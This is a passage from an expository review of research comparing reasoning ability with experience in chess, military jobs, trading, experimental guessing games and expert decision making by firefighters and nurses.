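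Researchers argued for years, often bitterly, about how much of the difference in skill between people is due to practice and how much to talent. Ericsson and two colleagues proposed in 1993 that differences in skill largely reflect deliberate practice, meaning effortful training aimed at particular weaknesses. Ericsson later wrote that IQ had no correlation with expert performance in chess, music, sports or medicine. In 2014 Brooke Macnamara, Hambrick and Frederick Oswald pooled the existing studies and found that deliberate practice explained a sizeable part of the variation in performance (about a quarter in games) but left a larger part unexplained. Ericsson replied that much of the practice they had counted was not deliberate, and the two sides exchanged rebuttals until his death in 2020. His objection was reasonable, since the children in Oxfordshire, for example, mostly played games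 at their clubs. But as Wiesend notes, if one can always say afterwards that somebody's practice was of the wrong kind, no result could count against the theory. Some of what practice fails to explain is also due to factors other than talent, such as starting age. Burgoyne and colleagues cite a study in which 24% of players who took up chess by the age of 12 reached international level, compared with 2% of those who started later.

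### Other contests

Research on the board game Go suggests one way experience could reduce an advantage in reasoning. Hambrick and colleagues describe a study by Masunaga and Horn of 263 players, from beginners to professionals. Fluid reasoning had an average correlation of 0.27 with choosing good moves in positions set by the researchers, and the correlation did not differ significantly between skill levels. But fluid reasoning had almost no correlation with the players' actual rank. Hambrick and colleagues suggest that the set positions were new to the players, whereas a skilled player in a real game can steer towards familiar ones. If they are right, experience helps a player both to reach familiar positions and to play them well. A test with set positions removes the first advantage, so it would overstate how much reasoning helps in a real game.

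Betting on horses is also competitive, since people who bet into a common pool win one another's money. Ceci and Liker compared 14 expert handicappers with 16 non-experts and found average IQs of 100.8 and 99.3, so people of ordinary intelligence can become experts at it. A later reanalysis found that experts with higher IQs were better at predicting which horse would start as favourite (a correlation of 0.35), while non-experts with higher IQs were worse at it. With so few people, either correlation could be due to chance.

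Small samples are a problem throughout this literature. Hambrick and colleagues list 15 studies that allow a comparison between levels of expertise, in fields including surgery, aviation, music and geology. Three suggest that ability matters less as expertise grows, ten do not, and two are unclear. The ten are not all evidence that ability stays equally important, because a small study can miss a real decline. In one of them, a test of spatial ability correlated at 0.39 with the performance of 48 inexperienced surgeons and at 0.02 with that of 45 experienced ones. The samples were too small to rule out chance as the reason for the difference, so the study is counted as finding no evidence of a decline.

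### Jobs

Studies of job performance have samples large enough to separate ability from experience, but they don't cover the effect of opponents, since nobody is normally trying to make a cook or a mechanic fail. For many years the standard view was that general mental ability predicts performance within an occupation better than job experience does, as Frank Schmidt and John Hunter concluded in their review *General mental ability in the world of work* (2004). The usually quoted correlation between ability and job performance, 0.51, came from an earlier paper by the same two psychologists.

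Few studies had observed a correlation that high. Schmidt and Hunter had corrected the observed figures upwards, partly to undo range restriction: employers don't hire at random, so the people studied were more alike than the applicants. The correction is sound in principle, but its result depends heavily on how varied one assumes the applicants were. In the invented chess club above, we can recover the correlation of 0.50 from 0.19 if IQ has a standard deviation of 15 in the wider population. If the standard deviation is only 10, the corrected correlation is 0.36.

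In *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (2022), Paul Sackett and colleagues argued that researchers had made large corrections to many studies without good grounds, and lowered the estimated correlation between ability tests and job performance from 0.51 to 0.31. HumRRO, an American research organisation, reported that structured interviews, in which every applicant answers the same questions, may be the best predictor. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance*, a meta-analysis of 153 samples from this century with 40,740 people, found a still lower average correlation of 0.16 before any corrections. Ability still predicts job performance, but less strongly than psychologists believed for decades.

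In American employment records from the 1970s, covering about 16,000 civilian workers, the correlation between intelligence test scores and supervisors' ratings declined somewhat with experience but was still 0.20 among people with more than ten years in the job. Supervisors' ratings are a rough measure of performance, however, since a supervisor may just like clever people.

Military studies have used better ones. Schmidt, Hunter and Alice Outerbridge (1986) analysed data on 1,474 soldiers in four jobs: armour crewman, armour repairman, supply specialist and cook. The soldiers had taken the Armed Forces Qualification Test (AFQT), a test of verbal and mathematical ability, and had carried out samples of their work to show their skill. AFQT scores correlated at 0.46 with how much the soldiers knew about their jobs, and this knowledge was the strongest influence on how well they did the work.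 So a good part of the abler soldiers' advantage came from having learned more about the job, which a clever newcomer would not yet have done. In a further analysis of the same jobs in 1988, the correlation between AFQT scores and performance on the work samples stayed between 0.38 and 0.42 throughout the first five years of service.

The largest source is a project that the US Department of Defense began in 1980. The National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991) describes it as highly unusual in the effort it put into making the measures of performance resemble the actual job, with hands-on tests of people's work. Hambrick and colleagues reanalysed the results for 10,088 people in 31 military jobs:

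| Months of service | People tested | Correlation of AFQT score with hands-on performance |
|---|---|---|
| 0–12 | 747 | 0.34 |
| 13–24 | 5,234 | 0.21 |
| 25–36 | 2,338 | 0.19 |
| 37 or more | 1,769 | 0.22 |

The correlation falls after the first year and then stays roughly level. An earlier analysis of the project divided people into bands by AFQT score. In the first year the highest band outperformed the lowest by about one standard deviation, and later by 0.5 to 0.6 standard deviations. Even after more than three years of service, the lowest band performed worse than the highest band had at the start.

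Hambrick and colleagues also fitted an equation to these data, which gives a rate of exchange between ability and experience. If A is a person's AFQT percentile and L the logarithm of the months served, both measured from the average of the sample, then the expected performance score is

50.0 + 0.096A + 8.12L − 0.052AL.

If the logarithm is to base ten, which fits the spread of service in the sample, doubling the time served adds 8.12 × 0.301 = 2.4 points for someone of average ability. An extra 25 percentile points on the AFQT also adds 2.4 points for someone with average service, so someone who scores 25 percentile points lower needs roughly twice as much service to do the job equally well. That means one extra year to match a colleague who has served for one year, but two extra years to match one who has served for two, because people learn more slowly as they gain experience.

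The last term in the equation makes the benefit of ability shrink with experience. Hambrick and colleagues call this effect "virtually nil" because it accounts for only 0.05% of the variation in performance. But the effect is larger than that suggests, since going from one year of service to four lowers the value of each AFQT point by 0.052 × 0.602 = 0.03, about a third of its average value. The drop in the table after the first year is consistent with this. However, a single equation for 31 jobs may confuse the effect of service with differences between jobs. *The Validity of General Cognitive Ability Predicting Job-Specific Performance Is Stable* (Hambrick, Burgoyne and Oswald, 2024) combined results from the separate jobs and found an effect close to zero. This is a better analysis, but it uses the same 10,088 people and so adds no new evidence. A summary with the same title by Riot IQ,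 a company that sells intelligence tests, notes that time in service predicted performance better than test scores did in many jobs, especially in the Navy and Air Force.

This evidence doesn't support the idea that experience makes ability irrelevant, at least in the first several years of a job, or that ability makes experience unnecessary. The first-year soldiers who outperformed low-scoring veterans had already been through military training, and they were doing tasks that an instructor can teach.

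### Tank crews and missile operators

Gunnery is closer to conflict. *Are Smart Tankers Better?* (Scribner et al., 1986) compared the AFQT scores of American tank crews with their results in firing exercises. Crews did better when their gunner and commander had higher scores. These exercises test how quickly and accurately a crew can find and hit targets under pressure, but the targets do not fire back or change their behavior in response to earlier crews.

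The clearest comparison between test scores and years of experience comes from air defence. In *Effect of Personnel Quality on the Performance of Patriot Air Defense System Operators* (1992), Orvis, Childress and Polich studied soldiers operating the Patriot, an anti-aircraft missile system, in simulated air battles. Operators have to decide quickly which aircraft are hostile, which to engage and how many missiles to fire at them. Those with higher scores on the Armed Forces Qualification Test (AFQT) lost less of what they were defending, destroyed more hostile aircraft and wasted fewer missiles. Moving up one AFQT category made at least as much difference as an extra year of operator experience or frequent training. After AFQT scores, the experience of the operator and the unit had the most consistent effect on performance.

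AFQT category IIIB covers roughly the 31st to 49th percentiles and category IIIA the 50th to 64th, so going up one category typically means gaining 15 to 25 percentile points. The Patriot result is therefore broadly consistent with the figures for military jobs in general, in which 25 points were worth one extra year of experience to a soldier with one year of service. These two different kinds of data suggest that an ordinary difference in ability between soldiers is worth a year or two of experience early in a career.

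The estimate could be off in either direction. Horowitz, Roberts and Pechacek reviewed such research in *Understanding and Managing Military Personnel Quality* (2019) and judged it most problematic where it estimates the benefit of skills such as those the AFQT measures, largely because of selection bias. If the ablest soldiers leave early for better jobs outside, for instance, those with long service will be less able on average than the recruits, and experience will look less useful than it is. If the army instead weeds out poor operators, experience will look more useful than it is, because only the better ones stay long enough to become veterans.

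A simulated air battle also leaves out most of what an opponent adds. The operators faced attacks designed in advance, and no enemy pilot was studying their reactions to change tactics next time. An operator with a year's experience of the simulator had probably learned how the system works and what an attack tends to look like. The study could not show whether that experience would be worth more or less against an enemy who knew about it.

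### Private investors

Stock traders face real, though mostly anonymous, opponents. When an investor buys a share that later does well, somebody else has usually sold it too cheaply. In *IQ, Trading Behavior, and Performance* (2012), Mark Grinblatt, Matti Keloharju and Juhani Linnainmaa combined Finnish share-trading records with scores from an intelligence test that nearly every Finnish man takes when conscripted.

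These data avoid two of the problems in the chess studies. Almost all young men take the test, so the researchers had scores for men of every level of ability, including those who later lost money. Most take it at around 20, so years of trading are unlikely to have improved their scores.

The investors with higher scores were better at picking shares and timing their trades, and they got better prices when they traded. They were also less prone to the disposition effect, the common mistake of selling shares that have risen and keeping those that have fallen. This last result may be the most informative for a newcomer, because avoiding the disposition effect takes no knowledge of any particular company or opponent, only a willingness to ignore the price one originally paid. Some of a clever beginner's gains in a competitive field may come from avoiding the usual beginner's mistakes.

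But the comparison is between private investors of differing ability, so it does not show how a bright first-year trader would do against a professional with twenty years' experience, or how much experience would make up for a lower score. Investing is also unusual in that an amateur who knows he has no advantage can buy a little of everything and earn roughly what the market earns, whereas a chess player has no move that guarantees an average result.

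### Gaps wider than the human range

The children in Oxfordshire had IQs between 83 and 157, and few samples extend much further. Data like these can show what difference 10 or 30 IQ points make within that range, but not whether the benefit continues, levels off or accelerates beyond it.

The IQ scale also does not extend far beyond the human range. Test makers define IQ by comparing people with one another, so a score of 130 means roughly that someone did better than 98% of people of the same age. An IQ of 300 would be more than 13 standard deviations above the average. No human population could be large enough for anyone to rank that high, and the score does not correspond to any known amount of reasoning ability. Estimating how many Elo points an IQ point is worth and multiplying by the IQ of an imaginary machine would therefore be meaningless.

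Ability accounts for only about 5% of the variation in chess skill, but that percentage describes differences within a particular group, so it doesn't show that a vastly better reasoner would gain little. In a club where every member had practised for exactly 5,000 hours, practice would account for none of the differences in rating, although no member could play well without it. Similarly, everyone in a human sample has a human brain, so the studies measure only the effect of the fairly modest differences in reasoning between people.

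The data on experience have a similar gap at the lower end. The chess players all knew the rules and had usually played for years, and the soldiers had trained for their jobs before being tested. Few of these studies include anyone as new to the field as the mathematician is to poker. The equation for military jobs gives no prediction for someone with no service, because zero has no logarithm.

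## Laboratory games that set reasoning against experience

Experimental economists can invent a game that no participant has played, decide who gets to practise it, and record every move. If all the players are new, the first round shows how well they do by reasoning alone, and later rounds show who learns faster. If some have practised, their extra winnings show how much the experience was worth. Researchers can also recruit professionals from another field and test whether their expertise carries over to the game.

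### The guessing game

The game that economists have used most to set reasoning against experience is the beauty contest. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100 without seeing the others' choices, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins a prize. The name comes from John Maynard Keynes's comparison of investing to a newspaper competition in which readers guessed which faces other readers would find prettiest.

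Pure reasoning leads to 0. The average cannot be more than 100, so the target, two thirds of the average, cannot be more than 66.7, and picking a higher number makes no sense. But if nobody picks a number above 66.7, the target cannot be above 44.4, so picking more than that makes no sense either. The next limits are 29.6 and 19.8, and after n steps the limit is 100 × (2/3)^n, which shrinks towards 0. Everyone picking 0 is also the game's only Nash equilibrium. The argument's weakness is that each step assumes all the other players have taken the previous one.

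Nagel (1995) proposed in *Unraveling in Guessing Games* that real players start from 50, the average if people choose at random, and reason only a few steps from there. A level-1 player expects an average of 50 and picks two thirds of it, 33.3. A level-2 player expects the others to pick 33.3 and so picks 22.2. A level-3 player picks 14.8, a level-4 player picks 9.9, and only players at level 10 or higher pick a number below 1.

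Nagel tried the game on 67 students in groups of 15 to 18, with a prize of about $13 a round. The average first choice was 36.7, so the target was about 24.5. Nobody picked 0. Someone who had reasoned all the way to 0 would have missed by 24.5 and lost to anyone who picked a number between 0 and 49. About a quarter of the students chose numbers near 22.2, which was close to the best choice.

With only two players, a player who chooses 0 in this game cannot lose, because two thirds of the average is always nearer to the lower number. With three, choices of 0, 22 and 33 give an average of 18.3 and a target of 12.2, so the player who chose 22 wins. A perfect reasoner who knows nothing about the other players therefore has a safe move against one opponent but not against two. In poker, too, the Nash equilibrium's guarantee holds only for two players.

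Each group played four rounds and saw all the numbers after each one. In one group the average fell from 39.7 to 28.6, then 20.2, then 16.7. The choices moved towards 0, but even in the fourth round only one of the 67 students picked a number below 1. Practice did not make them reason more deeply either. The most common choice stayed about two steps below the previous round's average, and Nagel could explain most changes by a simple habit. Players who had aimed too high aimed relatively lower the next time, and those who had aimed too low aimed relatively higher.

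### Finding out what other people pick

Newspaper readers have had much longer to think. *One, Two, (Three), Infinity* (Nagel, Bosch-Domènech and colleagues, 1999) analysed about 7,900 entries to contests in the *Financial Times* (where the winning number was 13), the Spanish business paper *Expansión* (17) and the German science magazine *Spektrum der Wissenschaft* (14.7). It also examined comments from 50 *Spektrum* readers who had worked out the equilibrium. Of these, 42% picked a number between 0 and 1, and lost. The others realised that most people would not work it out, but they usually still chose too low. The average choice of all 50 was 6, less than half the winning number.

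Trying the game on other people first seems to have worked better. Twenty-one *Spektrum* readers said they had done this, with friends or a school class, for example. Half of them picked a number between 12 and 17, the range that contained all three winning numbers, compared with 14% of all entrants. One had run his own internet contest with 150 players, where the winning number was 14.81. He entered 14.2 in the *Spektrum* game and narrowly missed the prize. Readers who ran trials were probably more careful than most, which may explain part of their success. But the 50 readers who solved the game were presumably careful too, and most of them picked numbers that were far too low.

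Zero is sometimes a reasonable choice. When game theorists played one another, between 20% and 40% of them picked it, so a very low number could win. A player needs to know how the particular group will choose, and cannot learn this from the rules.

One *Expansión* reader tried to influence the other entries instead, by e-mailing friends to ask them to enter 100 and pass the message on. This would have pulled the average up towards his own high number, but it had little effect among 3,696 entries. Laboratory experiments usually prevent such schemes by stopping players from communicating, which also removes one of the main ways a clever or well-connected competitor might win outside the laboratory.

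### Grandmasters

Bühren and Frank (2009), in *6000 chess players took part in our beauty contest*, ran the beauty contest game with readers of a chess website. The average guess was 32.2 and the target was 21.5, similar to the results in other groups. The 28 grandmasters guessed 33.0 on average. According to preliminary figures for all players, guesses were only about 1 closer to the target for every 333 extra points of chess rating. In a chess game, a 333-point lead gives an expected score of 0.87 out of 1.

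The grandmasters came no closer to the target than other players did, which counts against the idea that they saw 0 was the theoretical answer but rejected it because they knew others would not choose it. In a second round, everyone knew the first target and played only against people with similar ratings, so a grandmaster had good reason to expect able opponents. Bühren and Frank (2012) report in *Chess Players Performance Beyond 64 Squares* that even then the grandmasters behaved very much like other people, and they conclude that chess skill is largely specific to chess. One of the prizewinners had prepared by asking several groups of people, including mathematics classes.

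However, Frank offered only vouchers worth €200, €100 and €50, or about six cents per entrant, so a grandmaster had little reason to think for long. Chess skill also correlates only weakly with intelligence test scores, so the experiment is better evidence about whether chess skill transfers than about what a superior general reasoner would do.

### Who learns faster

In *Cognitive Ability, Character Skills, and Learning to Play Equilibrium*, Gill and Prowse (2016) measured reasoning directly by giving 780 students in Arizona a 60-question test on finding the missing piece of a visual pattern. They split the students into higher- and lower-scoring halves. The students then played ten rounds of the guessing game in groups of three. The target was 70% of the average, and each round's winner received $6. Each student knew which half their two opponents came from.

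In the first round the higher scorers picked 42.9 on average and the lower scorers 43.6, a difference that could easily be chance. In groups that mixed the two, the higher scorers went on to earn more, by 27 cents a round over the first five rounds (which could also be chance), 44 cents a round over the last five, and 79 cents in the final round. Average earnings were $2 a round, so the higher scorers earned about 50% more than the lower scorers in the final round and about 20% more over all ten.

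They seem to have done this by matching their choices better to their opponents. Simply picking lower numbers does not explain it, since both kinds of student chose much the same numbers on average in the mixed groups. In the model that Gill and Prowse fitted to the data, the higher scorers reasoned more steps ahead when their opponents were also high scorers, while the lower scorers made no such adjustment. In groups of only higher scorers, everyone picked 0 in 29% of the last two rounds, compared with 13% for groups of lower scorers.

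In this experiment, better reasoning gave players no initial advantage but helped them learn more efficiently. The higher- and lower-scoring halves differed by only 7 points on the test, so a larger difference might have produced an advantage from the start. The higher scorers also played far from perfectly, earning an estimated $4.61 less in the mixed groups than they would have with the best rule in the model.

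*On Cognitive Ability And Learning In A Beauty Contest* supports the opposite conclusion. Among 166 undergraduates in Florida, those who did better on a test of cognitive reflection (resisting a tempting wrong answer) picked lower numbers in the first round, but ability made no difference after that. Gill and Prowse note that this game had only three rounds and that the prize was a slightly better grade. Also, a lower number doesn't always win. Gill and Prowse's own experiment is better evidence about learning because it was larger and lasted longer, and because they paid players money and measured their earnings.

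### Veterans against newcomers

*Competing Against Experienced and Inexperienced Players* (Slonim, 2005) varied players' experience instead of their ability. *Does experience always pay?* (Slonim and Leider, 2006) later used the same design and describes it in detail. One player stays for a whole series of games, while the others join for a single game of several rounds and then leave. Everyone knows how often the others have played. The player who stays is chosen at random, so experienced players should be no smarter or more motivated than newcomers. This avoids the selection problem in studies of soldiers and chess clubs.

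In Slonim's beauty-contest games, the veterans earned more than the newcomers. The newcomers at first played the same way whether or not their opponents had experience, but they soon learned to take that experience into account. Whenever new players arrived, the chosen numbers stopped falling towards 0, presumably because the veterans expected beginners to pick high ones. Kocher, Sutter and Wakolbinger report in *The Impact of Naïve Advice and Observational Learning in Beauty-contest Games* (2007) that the veterans won more often in every round, but by a shrinking margin.

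The veterans' edge was short-lived, but the game makes it unusually easy for newcomers to catch up. In Slonim and Leider's version, newcomers saw everyone's choices after each round, whereas a poker player who folds usually keeps his cards hidden. The veterans had also played only a few earlier games in the same session, which could hardly give them the kind of knowledge a professional builds up over twenty years. And the experiment did not match clever newcomers with less clever veterans, so it can't show how much ability would have offset the veterans' lead.

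Newcomers can also use other people's experience. In an experiment with 96 students in Innsbruck, Kocher and colleagues let one member of some three-person groups see the average choices and targets from an earlier experiment. In other groups, one member received four sheets of advice written by people who had played once. Those who saw the figures did better than their opponents only for a time, and a simulation showed that they did not make full use of the figures. Those who received advice kept their advantage through all four rounds, although the advice was not very good. One sheet recommended starting at 0, and another recommended raising one's number from round to round, although the averages had been falling. Advice probably helped because it covered what to do in later rounds, which the others had to work out from the figures.

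Experience seems to help only when players compete for a fixed prize. Slonim and Leider tested nearly 400 participants in four games where players could raise or lower their combined earnings, such as by contributing to a common pool. Veterans and newcomers earned about the same in all four. The researchers suggest that some veterans may have tried to increase the total while others tried to take a larger share.

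A veteran who recognises a beginner can also take more risks. In *Opponent's Foresight and Optimal Choices* (Rampal, 2016), experienced players knew a strategy that was certain to win. They were more likely to give it up to try for a larger payoff if they learned that their opponent was inexperienced, or worked this out from watching the opponent play a computer, but doing so gave the beginner a chance to win.

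### Professionals in an unfamiliar game

A footballer taking a penalty must not let the goalkeeper guess which side he will choose. In equilibrium, he mixes the two sides in particular proportions and in no predictable order. *Professionals play minimax* (Palacios-Huerta, 2003) found that professionals do this in real matches. Their chances of success were the same whichever side they chose, and their earlier choices did not help predict the next one.

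In *Experientia docet*, Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2008) had professional footballers play a laboratory card game with the same structure as a penalty kick. The footballers played very close to the equilibrium, while students did not. The same difference appeared in a second game, which was unlike any the footballers had played before. In that game each player repeatedly chooses one of four cards, and the equilibrium is to play one card 40% of the time and the others 20% each. The footballers played them 39.8, 20.0, 19.8 and 20.4% of the time. If this result is right, people can transfer the skill of being unpredictable to a game that looks nothing like the one in which they learned it.

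Levitt, List and Reiley (2009), in *What Happens in the Field Stays in the Field*, could not reproduce this. They tested students, bridge professionals, 32 players and trainees from American soccer clubs, and 130 poker players at the 2006 World Series of Poker. The poker players should have been ideal subjects, since good poker requires unpredictable betting. Most had made money from the game the year before, and eleven had won a major title. Yet in a two-card game where the equilibrium was to play red 67% of the time, they played it 56% of the time, while the students played it 61% of the time. In the four-card game, about 20% to 45% of players, depending on the group, departed significantly from the equilibrium, compared with 5% of Palacios-Huerta and Volij's soccer players.

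One possible reason is that the players expected their opponents to make mistakes and tried to exploit them. To check this, Levitt and colleagues had 21 of the poker players, who were among the best in the world, face a computer that began with equilibrium play and punished any departure from it. They still did not play the equilibrium. Another 13 faced a computer that chose its cards at random with equal probabilities and did not adapt to them, which is easy to exploit once a player notices. They won 57.5% of the money in the four-card game, where the best possible strategy would have won 62.5%, and only 50.9% in the two-card game, where they could have done much better.

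The two studies differed in ways that might matter. The American footballers played 75 rounds in each of two roles, against teammates in their own locker rooms, while those in the earlier study played 200 rounds in a single role in a university laboratory. Few American professionals take a penalty in a match, so they may have had little skill to transfer. When the researchers asked twelve of them whether the card game reminded them of any other game, none mentioned penalties. That supports Levitt and colleagues' explanation that people often fail to use a skill because they don't recognise that it applies.

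The original result also looks less solid now. Wooders (2010), in *Does Experience Teach?*, reanalysed the data and found that the footballers had changed how often they played each card as the game went on. A player who overuses one card and later compensates will end with the right totals, but an opponent who notices can predict his choices. It seems that professionals sometimes carry strategic skill into a new game, but not reliably.

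A similar dispute concerns chess players in the centipede game, in which two people take turns choosing whether to end the game by taking the larger share of a sum or let the sum grow. A player who reasons backwards from the end, as chess players often do, will conclude that the first player should stop at once. Gill and Prowse compare two field experiments. In Palacios-Huerta and Volij's, 69% of the chess players who moved first stopped immediately, including every grandmaster. In a close replication by Levitt, List and Sally Sadoff, only 4% did, and none of them were grandmasters. Letting the sum grow can still be reasonable, because a player who expects the other to do the same can earn more by waiting.

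## Field studies of experts and forecasters

Laboratory games leave out most of what makes long experience valuable, so some psychologists study experts at work. Gary Klein interviewed fire commanders and others who have to decide quickly, and came to admire their intuition. Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong. The two worked together for several years to find out where they disagreed, and reported in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that they mostly agreed about when an expert's intuition deserves trust.

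Few of the experts in this research had an opponent. Fire commanders, for example, faced surprises, but not from someone who studied their habits. The research is therefore better evidence of what experience gives people than of how much of that advantage remains against an adversary.

### How fire commanders decide

Klein helped to found naturalistic decision making, the study of how experienced people make decisions at work, often in a hurry and without all the facts. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (1988), Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco asked 26 American fire officers, with an average of 23 years' experience, about difficult incidents they had handled. The researchers identified 156 points at which an officer could have chosen differently. At 127 of these, the officer recognised a familiar kind of situation and did what it usually called for, without considering an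 alternative. The researchers had expected officers to weigh two options against each other, but officers compared options at only 18 points and had to invent a response at the other 11. Many did not feel they had made decisions at all.

Klein and his colleagues called this recognition-primed decision making. It works like this:

1. The commander recognises the situation as a type he knows. This tells him which goals are realistic, which signs to watch, what should happen next and what the usual response is.
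2. He takes the usual response as his first option, without listing others.
3. If he has time and some doubt, he imagines carrying it out in this particular place.
4. If it works in his imagination, he gives the order. If he sees a problem he adapts the plan, and if he can't fix it he moves on to the next most typical response.

In one case a semi-conscious woman was hanging from the metal supports of a sign on a highway overpass. The commander first thought of the standard rescue harness, but it fastens from the front and she was face down. He imagined turning her over and saw that this would endanger both her and his crew. A second kind of strap had the same drawback, and he could not think of a simple enough way to adapt it. He remembered the belts that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, which buckle easily from behind. All this took less than a minute. But ladder belts are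 made to fit over thick coats, and the woman slipped through hers and fell, luckily into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. The commander realised only afterwards that he could have tied a rope to her wrists. With this method he had quickly found a reasonable option, but not the best one.

Experts can also use recognition to notice that something is wrong. Another officer led his men into a burning house and sprayed what looked like the source of the fire. The water had little effect, and the house was strangely hot and quiet. He ordered everyone out without knowing why, and within a minute the floor collapsed because the real fire was in the basement. He credited a "sixth sense", but Klein and colleagues think he noticed that the combination of heat, quiet and the water's weak effect didn't match earlier fires.

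Recognition helped much less when a fire was unlike anything the officers had seen. One fire, at an oil pumping station, took about a week to contain, and the local commanders eventually brought in consultants. They compared options or invented a response at 12 of 22 decision points there, but at 17 of 134 in all the other incidents. They also had more time to deliberate and did so in groups, which may explain part of the difference. An opponent who can create an unfamiliar situation might make an expert much slower.

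Earlier research on chess led to the same idea. Chess masters quickly think of a few very good moves, while novices consider more moves but worse ones. William Chase and Herbert Simon found that after a glance at a position from a real game, masters could reproduce it better than novices could, but they had no such advantage when the pieces were placed at random. They estimated that a master can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, and strong players need about a decade of serious play to learn them. That is 14 to 27 new patterns a day. A machine could go through positions from published games much faster, but there is no similar collection of examples of floors about to collapse.

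### Nurses, and what interviews leave out

Experts can sometimes be helped to explain knowledge they could not at first put into words. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1993 study by Crandall and Getchell-Reiter of nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit. The nurses could spot babies who were developing life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but at first could not say how. The researchers asked them about particular cases in detail and identified a range of signs. Some had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. Nurses at a second hospital confirmed the signs, and a training programme then taught them to newcomers. A reader today could learn in an afternoon some of what the nurses knew that was missing from the literature before 1993.

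*A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills* (Militello, 1995) used the same method to study how nurses detect a dangerous bowel disease in premature babies. Its early signs, such as a swollen abdomen, often have harmless explanations, so the nurses looked for combinations of them. Militello interviewed 14 nurses whom their managers had nominated as experts, with an average of ten years in intensive care, and five nurses with one to three years there. To her surprise, the two groups' strategies differed little. She suggested that two years of nursing might be enough to learn them. She may be right, but five nurses are very few, and interviews may not reveal how well each nurse applies a strategy.

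Most of this research relies on colleagues' judgement to identify experts. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, warn that someone, such as an astrologer, can reason consistently and impressively without being right. They think only people who can repeat a superior performance should be called experts.

Klein and colleagues did not apply that test in the fire study, because they were studying how the officers decided and not whether their decisions were correct. The officers were also describing events from memory, sometimes years later, and the researchers did not formally check whether different people would classify the same decision the same way. Interviews like these are a good way to find out what experienced people pay attention to, but they can't establish how much better experienced people's decisions are, or whether a clever newcomer with the same list of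 signs would do as well.

### Clinicians and formulas

Kahneman's scepticism began with a 1954 book by the psychologist Paul Meehl. It reviewed about 20 studies that compared predictions by professionals, mostly clinical psychologists, with predictions from simple statistical formulas, about outcomes such as success at college and the risk of violence. The formulas used only part of the information the clinicians had, but were more accurate in almost every case. A larger review in 2000, by William Grove and colleagues, covered 136 studies. Formulas did better in 63, clinicians in eight, and the other 65 showed no difference.

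Inconsistency explains much of this. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians judge from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He then built a separate formula to imitate each clinician's judgements. On new cases, the formulas were nearly always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. Each formula was based only on the clinician's own judgements, but it always gave the same answer for identical cases.

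A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how much inconsistency can reduce accuracy. If a clinician's usual way of weighing the evidence, applied consistently, would correlate at 0.40 with the truth, but random inconsistency makes up a quarter of the variation in the actual judgements, the correlation falls to 0.40 × √0.75, or about 0.35.

Meehl's results show that recorded experience, applied consistently, beat the personal experience of professionals. They don't show that reasoning beats experience, because a formula that adds up a few weighted scores does not reason, and its weights usually come from the records of many earlier patients. The results are still encouraging for a newcomer with access to good records. But Kahneman and Klein note that a formula also needs a measurable outcome, a body of similar cases, and conditions that are unlikely to change and make it obsolete. An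 opponent who works out the formula has a strong reason to change those conditions.

### When intuition deserves trust

Kahneman and Klein concluded that intuition can be trusted only if people work in a high-validity environment and have an adequate chance to learn it through long practice with quick, clear feedback. In a high-validity environment, cues reliably predict later events or the results of possible actions. Firefighting and medicine largely meet this condition. Nobody can develop sound intuition about the future prices of individual shares or long-term political events, however long they try, because these lack reliable cues.

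A high-validity environment can still be very uncertain. Kahneman and Klein give poker and warfare as examples, because the best moves reliably improve the chances of success without guaranteeing it. Feedback can also be misleading. An early twentieth-century doctor often had a hunch that a patient on his ward was about to develop typhoid, and checked by feeling the patient's tongue. His hunches were usually right because he infected the patients himself by not washing his hands between them.

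Experts' confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. While serving in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt certain that he could tell who would do well. Reports from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he felt just as certain about the next candidate.

In 1992 the psychologist James Shanteau sorted professions by whether researchers had found real expertise in them. Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots and chess masters did well, while stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and intelligence analysts did badly. Many in the second group have to predict what people will do, and some of those people want to deceive them. But chess masters also face opponents who want to beat them, so an adversary does not always prevent expertise, though it helps that chess players can see every piece on the board.

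### What an opponent does to the two conditions

An opponent can lower the validity of an environment by hiding cues, faking them or changing what they mean. Suppose a poker player makes a large bet with every strong hand and one weak hand in ten, and that strong and weak hands are equally common. The chance that a large bet is a bluff is then 0.1 / (1 + 0.1), or 9%. If the player notices that others always fold to his large bets and starts making them with half of his weak hands, the chance rises to 0.5 / (1 + 0.5), or 33%. A veteran who learned to fold to these bets, which was right at the time, now gives up the pot to a bluff in one of every three hands he folds to them.

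But an opponent can't change facts such as the number of aces in the pack, the range of a gun or the depth of a river. A veteran's knowledge of these facts keeps its value, though it is also the part of their knowledge that a newcomer is most likely to find in a book.

Opponents also interfere with learning. A poker player who wins with a bluff usually does not show his cards, so the loser does not find out whether folding was right. A deceiver may let his victim succeed several times before the trick that matters. Experts may also be slow to notice that something has changed. Larrick and Feiler describe an experiment where consumers who knew a lot about allergy medicines learned less about a new one than those who knew little, apparently because they thought they already understood it. When given a cue that the medicine was new, the knowledgeable consumers learned more than the others. An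 opponent who changes tactics will try not to provide such a cue. However, Kahneman and Klein regard the ability to notice an abnormal case, as the officer in the burning house did, as a mark of real expertise.

Constant change harms a veteran more than a newcomer at first, because the veteran has more knowledge that can go out of date. But it also removes the regularities the newcomer needs to learn. Whoever learns faster then has the advantage, unless the changes come too quickly for anyone to learn from.

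Competition can also hide the value of experience. Larrick and Feiler report that no American football team is reliably better than the others at choosing college players in the annual draft. Yet any team would easily outperform a group of novices, because every team employs excellent scouts. A clever outsider who saw only that luck explains the differences between teams might wrongly conclude that he could do as well as they do.

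### Intuition in war

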